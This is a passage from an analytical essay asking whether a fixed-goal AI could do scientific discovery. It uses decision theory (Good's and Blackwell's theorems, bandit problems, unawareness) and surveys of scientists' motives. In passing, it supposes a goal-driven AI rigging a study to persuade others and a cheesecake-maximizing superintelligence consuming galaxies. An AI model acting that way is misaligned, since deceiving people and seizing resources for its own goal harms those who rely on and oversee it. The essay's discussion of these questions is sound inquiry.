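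The first premise is plausible, but it is about where ideas come from. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can, and has good reason to, guess as wildly as one whose goal is knowledge.

The second premise is true of the objectives scientists set themselves during research, but the conclusion follows only if it is also true of final goals. To see the difference, suppose an AI in 1850 has one final goal, that as few people as possible die of malaria. Most doctors blame the disease on bad air from marshes, so the AI tries to discover what is wrong with the air. It has some marshes drained, and deaths fall, though not for the reason it expected. Then it finds a parasite in patients' blood, stops studying the air, and asks how the parasite gets from one person to another. It discovers that mosquitoes carry the parasite, so it looks for a poison that kills them. When the mosquitoes become resistant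 to the poison, it studies their genes.

By this point the AI is doing genetics, a science that did not exist in 1850, and it has dropped every research aim it began with. Its final goal has not changed, and it made all the other changes to serve that goal. It stopped studying air because that was not going to save many lives. (An AI whose final goal was to purify the air of marshes would have done worse, because its goal depended on a mistaken theory.) So although scientists keep revising their objectives, this does not show that they must be able to revise their final goals.

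Deutsch would probably reply that no idea should be exempt from criticism, and that a mind that cannot question its final goal cannot correct a mistake in it. That objection is fair if final goals can be mistaken. But a mistaken final goal need not lead to mistakes about scientific questions, such as how mosquitoes behave. His argument still needs an example of a scientific problem that nobody could solve without adopting a new final goal. His closest example is that people can get better at chess because they enjoy it, or by adapting ideas from their other interests. A fixed-goal AI could also adapt ideas from anything it had studied, though it might have studied fewer things.

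The third premise doesn't distinguish considering an idea from adopting it as a goal. Müller and Cannon pointed out that a chess program can't think about inventing a new game because it represents nothing beyond the board. A paperclip maximizer that had to bargain with chess lovers would need to understand why they love the game, but it could do that without coming to love chess.

Deutsch also cites historical evidence that human technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks this was because early cultures trained their children to dread anything new, until people aspired only to get the rewards and avoid the punishments. Human creativity, he remarks, produced stagnation rather than turning the planet into paperclips. But on his account, these cultures suppressed new ideas of every kind, including better ways of getting what people already wanted. A tribe that cared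 only about meat but welcomed any new method of hunting would be a better test of whether fixed aims prevent discovery, and we have no record of one.

He predicts that engineers will have to give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it". This prediction is about how to build a creative mind, not which minds are possible. Engineers have since used that method to build AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures earned two of its developers a share of a Nobel Prize, though people chose the problem.

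### Parker's epistemic projection

An AI that can change its research aims still needs a way to get from its final goal to a research problem. Parker (2023), in *The Epistemic Projection Approach to Values in Science*, describes how people do this through epistemic projection, which means reasoning from a broader aim, such as protecting public health, to a research problem that serves the aim but does not mention it.

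In Parker's main example, planners are deciding how a region should develop its housing. They worry that if summers get much hotter, people will need more electricity for air conditioning than the region can supply, and some will die from the heat. They offer a group of climate scientists up to $150,000 and nine months to find out what future summers will be like. The planners and scientists together turn the planners' concerns into instructions for the research.

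| The planners' concern | The instruction for the research |
|---|---|
| Extreme heat could cause power shortages and deaths | Estimate how much more often hot days, heatwaves and runs of hot nights will occur by the middle of the century |
| Underestimating the heat would be more dangerous than overestimating it | When one of these errors is unavoidable, risk overestimating |
| Most heat deaths happen when people cannot cool down at night | Give priority to accuracy about hot nights |
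| The recommendations need political legitimacy | Use the government's official weather records as the baseline |
| Precise predictions are impossible, but rough ones would help | Report a decrease, or an increase of under 50%, 50 to 150%, or over 150% |

Housing and deaths don't appear in the instructions, and Parker points out that another team could follow them without knowing what the research was for. Scientists with no practical decision in mind might have calculated average summer temperatures instead, which would have helped the planners less.

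A fixed-goal AI could be both the planner and the scientist. The malaria AI could start from the goal of saving lives, reason its way to the question of which genes protect mosquitoes from a particular poison, and then work on that question as any geneticist would. Parker allows researchers to revise a research problem if they realize a different one would serve the aim better, as the malaria AI did several times.

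An aim can also corrupt research. Parker imagines planners who oppose all development and ask for a climate model they know exaggerates warming. She rules this out by requiring that a study not be designed to reach a particular conclusion regardless of the truth. A fixed-goal AI might well rig a study to persuade someone else, but it would have no reason to rig one it planned to rely on itself.

Epistemic projection works only when someone already has an idea of what is relevant. The planners, for example, knew that heat kills people. In 1850, nobody could have reasoned from malaria to pea plants, yet genetics grew out of the pea-crossing experiments that Gregor Mendel would soon begin.

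### Automating the choice of problems

Engineers are already building software to help choose problems. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, Khosrowi contrasts this software with systems like AlphaFold, which carry out tasks that people set. Some of the problem-choosing software learns from published papers to predict which ideas scientists will connect next. Its developers often treat the predictions as recommendations.

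Khosrowi objects that a topic may be likely to attract researchers only because there is money for it or because well-connected people work on it. Published papers also leave out promising ideas that nobody pursued. And if scientists follow the software's recommendations, its predictions will come true whether or not the topics were any good, just as a forecast that a bank will run short of money can cause the shortage by leading customers to withdraw their savings. The software might then draw people away from discoveries they would have made without it.

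Khosrowi thinks the developers lack an independent standard for what is worth pursuing. A fixed-goal AI would have one, because it could judge a question by how much the answer would help it achieve its goal. It would still have to predict which answers would help, and if it learned to predict this from published papers, its predictions would reflect the gaps in those papers.

Khosrowi argues that people often discover and negotiate their values during research, which makes it hard to settle the goals first and leave a machine to find the best research for achieving them. For example, machine learning researchers ran into problems of bias and fairness only as the field advanced, and these problems then changed what they worked on.

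This is a better challenge to fixed goals than anything about chess, but it is not decisive. People who objected to biased hiring software generally cared about fairness already and learned that software could be unfair. But researchers had to choose between definitions of fairness, and a general wish to be fair may not have been enough to settle the choice. People with vague goals have to make them more precise as they go along. That is a good reason not to give a machine a final goal too early, but it does not show that a machine with a precise goal would be worse at research.

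Khosrowi also mentions the view that a discovery is significant only if humans played the right part in judging it significant. On this view, no machine could set the agenda of science, however good its choices were. The view concerns who is entitled to choose, and Khosrowi does not take a side.

The physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion are more hopeful about automation. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), they want philosophers to help turn curiosity, surprise and interest into quantities that a program can calculate and maximize. If this worked, it would cast doubt on Polanyi's view that nobody can define scientific interest dispassionately.

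For surprise, computer scientists already use two measures. Surprisal is high when an observation was improbable:

surprisal = −log₂ P(data)

Bayesian surprise is high when an observation changes what we believe. It compares the probability of each hypothesis *h* before and after the observation, and adds up the results:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(*h* | data) × log₂ [P(*h* | data) / P(*h*)]

Suppose we draw a coin from a bag in which half the coins are normal and half have two heads, then toss it and get tails. The chance of that was 1 in 4, so the surprisal is 2 bits. The probability that the coin is normal has risen from ½ to 1, so the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. If we toss the coin ten more times, every possible sequence has a 1 in 1,024 chance. The result therefore carries 10 bits of surprisal but no Bayesian surprise, because we already knew the coin was normal. A program designed to maximize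 surprisal could go on tossing coins forever, while one designed to maximize Bayesian surprise would move on to something else.

Krenn and Champion acknowledge that neither measure captures the emotion of surprise. A fixed-goal AI would need to identify which surprises matter, though it might not need to feel the emotion.

Scientific interest is harder to define. Psychologists often say that people find something interesting if it is new and complex but seems understandable. Krenn's program SciMuse generates research ideas, and more than a hundred research group leaders have rated over 4,000 of them. According to Khosrowi, they gave nearly a quarter of the ideas 4 or 5 out of 5, and Krenn and a colleague have trained other programs to predict such ratings. But Krenn and Champion admit that they "cannot yet explain what makes an idea or discovery interesting". So Polanyi may be right that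 the sense of what is interesting resists definition, even if a program can learn to imitate it. The ratings measure only how interesting an idea sounds, not what would come of pursuing it.

Another of Krenn and Champion's examples is Chef Watson, an IBM program from 2013 that invented recipes. It looked for recipes that scored well on both novelty, measured by Bayesian surprise, and how pleasant they were likely to taste. Chefs judged many of the results to be new and good. In principle, the taste score could be replaced with a score for anything, such as the strength of a wire. But a cook can find out the same day whether a recipe is good, whereas it took decades for anyone to see how important Mendel's pea experiments were.

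### Problems that a fixed goal might hide

Krenn and Champion warn that artificial scientists could have "systematic blind spots", whole areas they leave unexplored because of hidden biases in their design or the wrong objectives. This is the most plausible form of the claim that finding problems requires free choice of aims. A fixed goal might stop an AI from seeing that a problem matters, even if it wouldn't stop the AI from solving the problem once it had seen this.

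Seeing why a subject is worth studying often requires some knowledge of it. Simon noticed something odd about Milwaukee's budget only because he had studied economics. An AI that cared only about malaria and knew nothing about heredity would see nothing remarkable in a row of peas. It would have no apparent reason to learn about heredity, so it might never find out what it was missing. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman have argued that this is common, because the discoveries that lead to an ambitious goal rarely resemble it.

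Human scientists also have blind spots, for example where there is no funding, but their interests vary, and Mendel did not have to persuade a malaria doctor that his peas were worth studying. A paperclip maximizer would be better off than the malaria AI, because more kinds of knowledge could turn out to be useful to it. Either AI could also set aside some of its resources for questions with no visible bearing on its goal, but it would have to decide how much to set aside and which of the countless such questions to study.

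## What the mathematics of information value shows

An agent can use decision theory to calculate exactly how much a piece of research is worth to it, if it already knows what it might find and what it could do in response. The method is the same for every goal, so it is good evidence that a fixed-goal AI would investigate the world. But it depends on assumptions that often fail at the frontier of science.

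### What a test is worth

Suppose a paperclip maximizer can use a batch of wire in two ways. Process A makes 100 paperclips. Process B is new and has a 0.4 chance of working. If it works, it makes 150 paperclips, and otherwise it makes 50. On average B would make 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90, so the AI should use A.

Now suppose a perfect test could show in advance whether B works. The AI would have a 0.4 chance of learning that B works, in which case it would use B and make 150 paperclips. Otherwise it would use A and make 100. With the test, it can expect 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 100 = 120 paperclips, 20 more than without it. This difference is the value of information, and the AI should run the test if doing so would reduce its output by less than 20 paperclips.

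Most tests are imperfect, so suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not B works. Each entry below is the probability of a test result multiplied by the number of paperclips the AI could then expect.

| | Test says B works (probability 0.44) | Test says B fails (probability 0.56) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Use B | 54 | 36 | 90 |

For example, the 54 is 0.32 × 150 + 0.12 × 50, where 0.32 is the chance that B works and the test result is favourable, and 0.12 is the chance that B fails but the result is still favourable. Without the test, the AI has to choose one row, and the better row gives 100. With the test, it can choose the better entry in each column, which gives 54 + 56 = 110, so the imperfect test is worth 10 paperclips. A test that was right only 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result would only make B as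 good as A.

### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent. Such an agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis, updates these probabilities on the evidence by the rules of probability, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, for example, utility could be the number of paperclips made.

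The proof, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out in full, amounts to the table above with letters in place of numbers. Let *g*(*j*, *k*) be the entry in row *j* and column *k*, that is, the probability of result *k* times the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Then

max over *j* of [Σₖ *g*(*j*, *k*)] ≤ Σₖ [max over *j* of *g*(*j*, *k*)].

The left side is the total of the best single row, which is what the agent can expect if it acts without the information. The right side is the sum of the best entry in each column, which is what the agent can expect if it gets the information before acting. The right side cannot be smaller, because an agent picking an entry from each column could pick them all from the best row. It is larger unless one row is at least as good as the others in every column.

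The proof works whatever the utilities measure, whether paperclips or lives saved. According to Torsell, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument before Good, in 1931, and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

The theorem is less obvious than it may sound, because evidence can be true and still mislead, as Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The imperfect test has a 12% chance of wrongly favouring process B, in which case the AI makes 50 paperclips instead of 100, and a 32% chance of correctly favouring B, in which case it makes 150 instead of 100. Good proved that the gains at least make up for the losses on average, by the agent's own probabilities.

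Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that we may want knowledge for its own sake or because it helps us make decisions. Good's theorem assumes only the second reason, which applies equally to a paperclip maximizer.

But the theorem does not give every agent a reason to learn the same things. Suppose an AI has to fill an order for 50 paperclips and has no use for extra ones. Even the perfect test of process B is worth nothing to it, because both processes always make enough. The test is also worthless to an AI that needs 120 paperclips and has no use for fewer. Only B could make that many, so the AI would use B whatever the test showed.

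An agent that wanted only accurate beliefs would value the test in all these cases. Pettigrew describes the philosopher Graham Oddie's version of the theorem, which replaces practical success with accuracy. Oddie's agent would value almost any evidence that might change its beliefs, while a paperclip maximizer would value evidence only if it might change what the AI does.

### Which experiments every goal would favour

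The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every possible goal. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives a modern statement. We can describe an experiment by a table with a row for each possible state of the world and a column for each possible result, where the entries are the probabilities of the results. Blackwell's theorem is that experiment *P* is at least as useful as experiment *Q* in every decision problem if and only if *Q* is a garbling of *P*. This means that someone who saw only the result of *P* could imitate *Q* by adding random noise. In symbols, there is a table of probabilities *M* such that

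*PM* = *Q*.

The 80% test, for example, is a garbling of the perfect test. One can imitate it by reversing the perfect test's result one time in five.

If *Q* is a garbling of *P*, an agent that has run *P* can add the noise itself and then act as it would have on *Q*, so it cannot be worse off with *P*. It is harder to prove the other half of the theorem, that if *Q* is not a garbling of *P*, some agent would do better with *Q*. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved this only for two possible states of the world. Others extended the proof to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

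Agents with completely different goals should agree about some purchases. If blurring one microscope's images would exactly reproduce another's, then a paperclip maximizer, an AI working on malaria and a curious biologist should all choose the sharper microscope if the two cost the same.

They may disagree in other cases, even if they are studying the same thing. Suppose there are two new tests of process B. A strict test passes half of the processes that work and none that don't. A lenient test passes all the processes that work and half of those that don't. Only a pass on the strict test proves that B works, and only a fail on the lenient test proves that it doesn't. Neither test is a garbling of the other, because adding noise to one test's results cannot produce proof that those results didn't already provide.

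The paperclip maximizer would prefer the strict test, because with it the AI can expect 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110 paperclips. With the lenient test, it would use B after a pass and A after a fail, and could expect 0.4 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 105 paperclips.

Now suppose an AI wants money and has a buyer who will pay $100 for 150 paperclips, $20 for 100, and nothing for 50. Without a test it would use B, which brings in $40 on average. The strict test is worth nothing to this AI because it would use B even after a fail. B would still have a 1 in 4 chance of working, so it would be worth $25 on average, while A would be worth $20. The lenient test is worth $6 because there is a 0.3 chance that B would fail it, and the AI would then gain $20 by switching to A.

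Most pairs of real experiments are probably like the strict and lenient tests. Adding noise to a telescope's observations of Mars would never produce a microscope's pictures of mosquitoes. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) offers two rankings that cover more pairs than Blackwell's, with applications to decisions between two actions. But no complete ranking of experiments suits every goal.

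An AI's goal would therefore shape which sciences it pursued, which supports Krenn and Champion's worry about blind spots.

### Exploring and exploiting

Often the only way to find out whether something works is to use it. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines without knowing which pays best. Each pull wins or loses money and also gives information about the machine. The gambler has to divide the pulls between exploring (trying machines to learn about them) and exploiting (playing whichever seems best so far).

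Suppose our paperclip maximizer has to choose a process every day for *n* days. Process A makes 100 paperclips a day. Process B makes 150 every day if it works, with probability 0.4, and 50 every day if it doesn't. If the AI tries B on the first day and finds that it fails, it can go back to A. The number of paperclips it can expect is

0.4 × 150*n* + 0.6 × [50 + 100(*n* − 1)] = 120*n* − 30,

compared with 100*n* if it always uses A. With only one day left, it should use A, which makes 100 instead of an expected 90. With two days left, it should try B, for an expected 210 instead of 200. With ten days, trying B is worth 1,170 and sticking to A is worth 1,000.

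A fixed-goal AI may try an option that currently looks worse than the alternative. An onlooker might think the AI was curious, but it tries the option only because it could use what it learns later. The more time it has left, the more it should explore. A paperclip maximizer that planned to operate for a billion years would have much more reason to try unpromising things than a scientist whose grant runs out in three years.

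An AI that explores optimally can still miss the better option. Suppose a working version of B makes 150 paperclips on 80% of days and 50 on the rest, while a faulty version makes 150 on only 20% of days. With three days left, the AI should try B first, which gives it an expected total of about 307 paperclips instead of the 300 it would get from A alone. If B makes only 50 on the first day, the AI should switch to A for the other two. But a working version has a 20% chance of making only 50 that day, and the AI would then never find out that it had abandoned a better process. With more days left, the AI should give B more chances, but bad luck could still make it give up on B.

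In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use this kind of reasoning to explain why an AI would not need a sense of boredom to keep trying new things. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, never making the same cake twice. It would also explore any technology with the slightest chance of helping. When it no longer expected any noticeable improvement, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cake it had found and eat that forever.

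This AI would do an enormous amount of research, but it would eventually stop. If it had overlooked a whole type of cheesecake by then, it would probably never discover that type. Someone who loved novelty for its own sake would have kept looking, but would also have eaten a lot of inferior cake.

### Clues with no evident use

So far the AI has known exactly which decision its information would help with, but scientists rarely know this. Pettigrew explains that Good's theorem still holds if the agent is unsure which decision it will face, as long as it assigns a probability to each one and takes account of what it learns from finding out which one it faces. Suppose a paperclip maximizer sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that knowing the age of a certain rock will someday let it make a million more paperclips. Its expected gain from dating the rock is 1,000 paperclips, even though the answer will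 probably never matter.

The hard part is estimating a probability like 1 in 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the AI estimate it from past cases where curiosity happened to lead to something useful, such as digging up odd-looking patches of dirt. Suppose the AI has dug up 1,000 patches, giving up 1 paperclip for each, and found scrap metal worth 5,000 paperclips under one of them. Without knowing what is under the next patch, it can estimate that the contents are worth about 5 paperclips on average. That is more than the 1 paperclip it gives up by digging, so it should keep digging.

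Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is not very well suited to science, because it evolved long before there was any physics to learn. For a long time people were satisfied with Thor's anger as the explanation for thunderstorms, and students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful. Evolution needed a huge number of examples to build our instincts, while an AI could change its policy as soon as it noticed that different kinds of question were producing useful answers. They think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, to avoid wasting time on useless puzzles.

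They also ask why an AI that already investigated odd things would want to enjoy doing so. We open car doors because we want to get into cars. Few of us would take a pill that made us enjoy opening them, and anyone who did might keep opening doors instead of driving to the shops.

This is a good argument that a capable AI would not need to start valuing curiosity for its own sake. But the AI may not be able to estimate the value of odd clues as well as the argument requires, because in science the benefits may be rare and enormous. Suppose that 1 strange pattern in 10,000 leads to a discovery worth 100 million paperclips, so that a pattern is worth 10,000 paperclips on average. An AI that had studied 1,000 patterns would still have about a 90% chance of having found nothing, and judging by its records, strange patterns would then seem a waste of time.

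The AI could do better by learning from other people's records as well as its own, or by assuming from the start that a run of failures proves little. A curiosity drive could also help by keeping the AI investigating through a long run of failures. But an engineer who didn't know how often strange patterns turn out to be worth investigating would struggle to decide how strong to make the drive.

### When free information does harm

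Good's theorem assumes that observing something does not change it. Skyrms illustrates how this assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights the match to make sure it is dry, which leaves it useless when it is needed.

The agent must also expect to reason well after getting the information. Ulysses expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks near their island were safe, so he had good reason not to act on what he heard. An AI that expected a message to corrupt its reasoning would have a similar reason not to read it.

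A blurry instrument can also do harm if its user cannot correct for the blur. Pettigrew discusses an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which a clock has one hand and no numbers. You start out thinking that every hour is equally likely. You can see where the hand points only to within an hour, so if it points to 2, you can tell only that it is at 1, 2 or 3. Suppose you have to bet on whether the hour is odd or even. When it is 2, two of the three hours you think possible are odd, so you bet on odd and lose. When it is 3, you bet on even and lose. Because this happens at every hour, you would do better to bet without looking.

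You could avoid this problem by reasoning that you see "1, 2 or 3" only when the hand is at 2, but philosophers disagree about whether someone with blurry vision could know exactly what she was seeing. Someone who could test the instrument on known hours would be in a better position.

Agents that dislike risk in certain ways may refuse free information too. Pettigrew explains this with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. You hold one of 100 lottery tickets and can choose a prize of £1 million if your ticket is one of the last 11, or £5 million if it is one of the last 10. Many people choose the £5 million. Someone then offers to tell you, before you choose, whether your ticket is one of the last 11. If it is, you will be choosing between a certain £1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of £5 million, and you might then take the certain £1 million. If you prefer the gamble now and know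 you would give it up after hearing the news, you may not want to hear it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under the plausible decision theories it considers, Good's theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs instead of an exact probability for each hypothesis.

Another exception arises under evidential decision theory, on which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. In Skyrms's version of Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box, either alone or with a clear box containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. She offers to let you look inside before you choose. Whatever you see, you will take both boxes, because this gets you an extra $1,000. But taking both is evidence that she predicted it and left the closed box empty,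 so under evidential decision theory you should not look.

These exceptions come from how an agent learns or makes decisions, not from its goals. They show that a badly designed paperclip maximizer might avoid useful information, but not that also valuing knowledge for its own sake would improve its research.

### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A more serious problem for science is that an agent can calculate the value of information only from hypotheses it already has. If the malaria AI of 1850 had only hypotheses about what is wrong with marsh air, it would calculate that an experiment on mosquitoes was worth nothing, because no result would favour one kind of bad air over another. Good's theorem would not correct this, so the AI could follow the mathematics perfectly and still spend all its money on air samples.

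Economists say that such an agent is unaware of some possibilities, which is different from thinking them improbable. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can then have negative value, even if the agent has correct probabilities for everything it is aware of. This is because the agent misunderstands what changes in its own awareness reveal. It can treat a new danger coming to its attention as a clue, but it can't do the same when no danger comes to its attention, because it doesn't know what it is failing to think about.

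In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defines a value for becoming aware of new possibilities. In his model, this value and the value of information add up to a constant, so the more an agent would gain from becoming aware of new possibilities, the less it would gain from finding out which of the ones it already knows is true. The malaria AI would be in roughly this position, with little to gain from more air samples and much to gain from the idea that insects carry disease.

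An agent might try to allow for its ignorance by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something it has not thought of. Suppose the malaria AI gives this hypothesis a probability of 1%, then observes a result that had a 1 in 1,000 chance under every bad-air theory. If it compared only those theories, the result would not change their probabilities. But if it guesses that the result had a 1 in 10 chance under the catch-all hypothesis, the probability of that hypothesis rises to about 50%, which gives the AI good reason to look for a new theory.

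The guess of 1 in 10 has no firm basis, because nobody can say what an unknown theory predicts. An AI can use the catch-all hypothesis to decide when to look for new ideas but not where to look, since nothing in the hypothesis points to mosquitoes.

Reverse Bayesianism is one proposal for how an agent should adjust its probabilities when it thinks of a new hypothesis. The agent keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses the same. If two hypotheses had probabilities of 60% and 40%, and a new one deserves 20%, the old ones should fall to 48% and 32%. The rule does not produce the new hypothesis, and someone still has to decide that it deserves 20%.

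Deutsch's point that updating probabilities does not produce new explanations therefore holds for an agent with any goal. An agent that loves knowledge may have an advantage because it looks at more things and so is more likely to find something that suggests a new idea. None of these theorems establishes how large that advantage is.

### The cost of working it out

Even an agent that has thought of every relevant hypothesis may be unable to calculate the best research plan. Suppose it is considering 100 experiments, each with two possible results. At any time, it has either not done a given experiment or seen one of the two results, so each experiment has 3 possible states, and together they have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, combinations. To find the best plan by checking every case, the agent would have to work out what to do next in each one.

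The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in the late 1980s and early 1990s that a program should treat its own calculations as actions with benefits and drawbacks. Another step of calculation is worth taking if the expected improvement in the program's decision outweighs the loss from the delay. Estimating that improvement also takes calculation, so Russell and Wefald used approximations, such as assuming that the program would act immediately after the next step.

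Suppose the 80% test of process B takes 4 paperclips' worth of resources to run. The test is worth 10, so the AI should run it. But if working this out uses 7 paperclips' worth of computing time, the AI will end up 1 paperclip worse off than if it had just used A. It might do better with a rule such as always testing a new process when the test takes few resources.

Skyrms points out that an agent that never turns down free information will never act if it can put off its decision indefinitely and always has more to learn. Good's theorem does not apply to this policy, because it compares deciding now with learning something and then deciding, and this agent never decides. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, which makes the calculation harder still.

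Real agents therefore have to rely on heuristics. An AI could learn rules such as repeating any experiment with a surprising result, or spending a twentieth of its budget on questions with no known use. Such rules are easy to follow, and some of them would lead the AI to ideas it had not thought of. But Good's theorem does not apply to an agent that follows them instead of maximizing expected utility. No theorem guarantees that rules learned from old problems will suit new ones, and a rule that worked well in metallurgy might work badly in genetics. Experiments can test how well such rules work. Some add a reward for curiosity to a program, and others measure how well AI models choose experiments.

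Human curiosity comes with no guarantee either, so a physicist who follows it is also relying on a rule of thumb.

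## What motivates human scientists, and whether it affects their results

Famous scientists are a biased sample for judging whether science needs curiosity, because few people write biographies of equally passionate scientists who found nothing. Yet people who think science needs curiosity usually have famous scientists in mind, as Polanyi did when he wrote about Kepler's passion for harmony. Surveys cover more ordinary researchers and can compare curiosity with other motives, such as money.

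### Motives and patents

*What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2010) used a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates who did research and development for companies. In 2001, the respondents rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor in the previous five years. The average was 3.66, but 40% of respondents had none.

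Scientists who cared more about intellectual challenge and independence tended to have more patent applications. A difference of one standard deviation, or just under half a point on the scale, was associated with 19% more applications, after adjusting for factors such as field, experience and type of work. For interest in salary, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with 15.9% more. Wanting to contribute to society had no detectable association with the number of applications.

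In Sauermann and Cohen's study, wanting money predicted inventions almost as well as wanting a challenge. When they compared people only with others at the same company, the link between inventions and the desire for salary weakened, while the links with the desire for challenge and independence stayed strong.

Allowing for hours worked barely changed the links between motives and applications, even though someone who worked 59 hours a week could expect 87% more applications than someone who worked 40. Sauermann and Cohen conclude that motives mainly affect how people work, perhaps by influencing which projects they choose or how widely they look for solutions. This result best supports the critics of fixed-goal AI, since it suggests that people who want a challenge may choose better problems. However, the survey did not measure how they chose them.

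The survey also can't establish cause and effect, because some of the patent applications were older than the ratings and success may give people a taste for challenge. However, Sauermann and Cohen found that people's earlier patent output did not predict how their ratings changed between 2001 and 2003.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that nearly everyone in the survey cared about intellectual challenge. The average rating was 3.75 out of 4, so the study largely compared people who found it very important with people who found it fairly important. That makes it a poor basis for predicting how a mind with no interest in challenge would do.

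### Enjoyment and performance

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake, and extrinsic when they do it for a reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) combined the results of 183 samples totaling 212,468 people. The correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in intrinsic motivation therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance.

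The relationship was stronger for the quality of people's work than for the quantity. Cerasoli and colleagues estimated how well intrinsic motivation and financial incentives each predicted performance when considered together:

| | Intrinsic motivation | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Quantity of work | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Discovery presumably depends more on quality than on quantity. If these figures applied to scientists, paying them by results might lead to more papers but not much better ones.

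It is unclear how far these findings apply to scientists. Of the 183 samples, 125 came from schools and colleges, and one study supplied more than half of the participants. The figures for incentives came from a separate meta-analysis. People also tend to enjoy what they are good at, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that some of the influence may run from performance to motivation.

Even if enjoyment improves people's work, the reason may have more to do with human psychology than with what discovery requires. People get bored, and a bored chemist may ignore an odd result because she wants to go home. Rewards can make this worse. The economist Zuzana Irsova and colleagues note that psychologists have argued since at least 1971 that paying people for an enjoyable task can crowd out the enjoyment. A paperclip maximizer might not need enjoyment to keep its attention on the work.

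Studies of human scientists can't test whether discovery needs values that a fixed-goal AI would lack, because human scientists all have many motives. Someone who took a research job purely for the salary may still get curious, want her colleagues' respect and hate being wrong. Researchers can only compare people who have more of one motive with people who have less of it.

Evidence about how to fund and organize research is more useful here because it can show which ways of searching lead to discoveries, and an AI could search in those ways whatever its motives.

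### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail, and they advised him to drop it. He took the money and spent most of his effort on the third project, which later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. When he applied for a renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

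Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to introduce a study of whether funders can encourage such gambles. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chose people instead of projects. It usually appointed them for five years at first and let them change direction whenever they liked. Their recent achievements mattered little in their first review but a great deal in the second.

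The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied on other funders, especially the NIH. To make the comparison fairer, Azoulay and colleagues left out people with no close counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled the HHMI scientists' pre-appointment records. They also looked at how each person's output changed.

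By the study's estimates, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. It also led to more failures, with 35% more papers that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. HHMI scientists also worked on newer topics and moved further from their earlier work.

HHMI scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. But HHMI scientists had more failures as well as more successes, which one would not expect if HHMI had merely picked better scientists.

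HHMI still dropped scientists who did not produce results, but it waited longer to do so. Scientists who want their funding renewed have a reason to explore if they have time to recover from a failure, just as the paperclip maximizer had more reason to try process B with ten days left than with one. *Fire in the Belly?* (Sauermann, 2017) analysed a survey of over 10,000 research employees and found that people at start-ups had more patents than people at established companies. Their greater willingness to take risks explained part of the difference.

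Azoulay and colleagues' results also support the view that scientists need freedom to change their research aims. But a fixed-goal AI, like the malaria AI, would have this freedom. It would resemble an NIH scientist only if its goal had a short deadline or its designers made it stick to a plan.

### Tracing inventions back to their sources

In the 1960s, two US government agencies studied what kind of research leads to useful inventions. Both worked backwards from the inventions, but they reached opposite conclusions.

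In the Defense Department's study, Project Hindsight, teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft, to find advances that earlier versions had not used. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes 710 such advances. Of these, 61% came from work aimed at the needs of a specific system. Undirected research, in which scientists were trying to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem, accounted for well under 1%.

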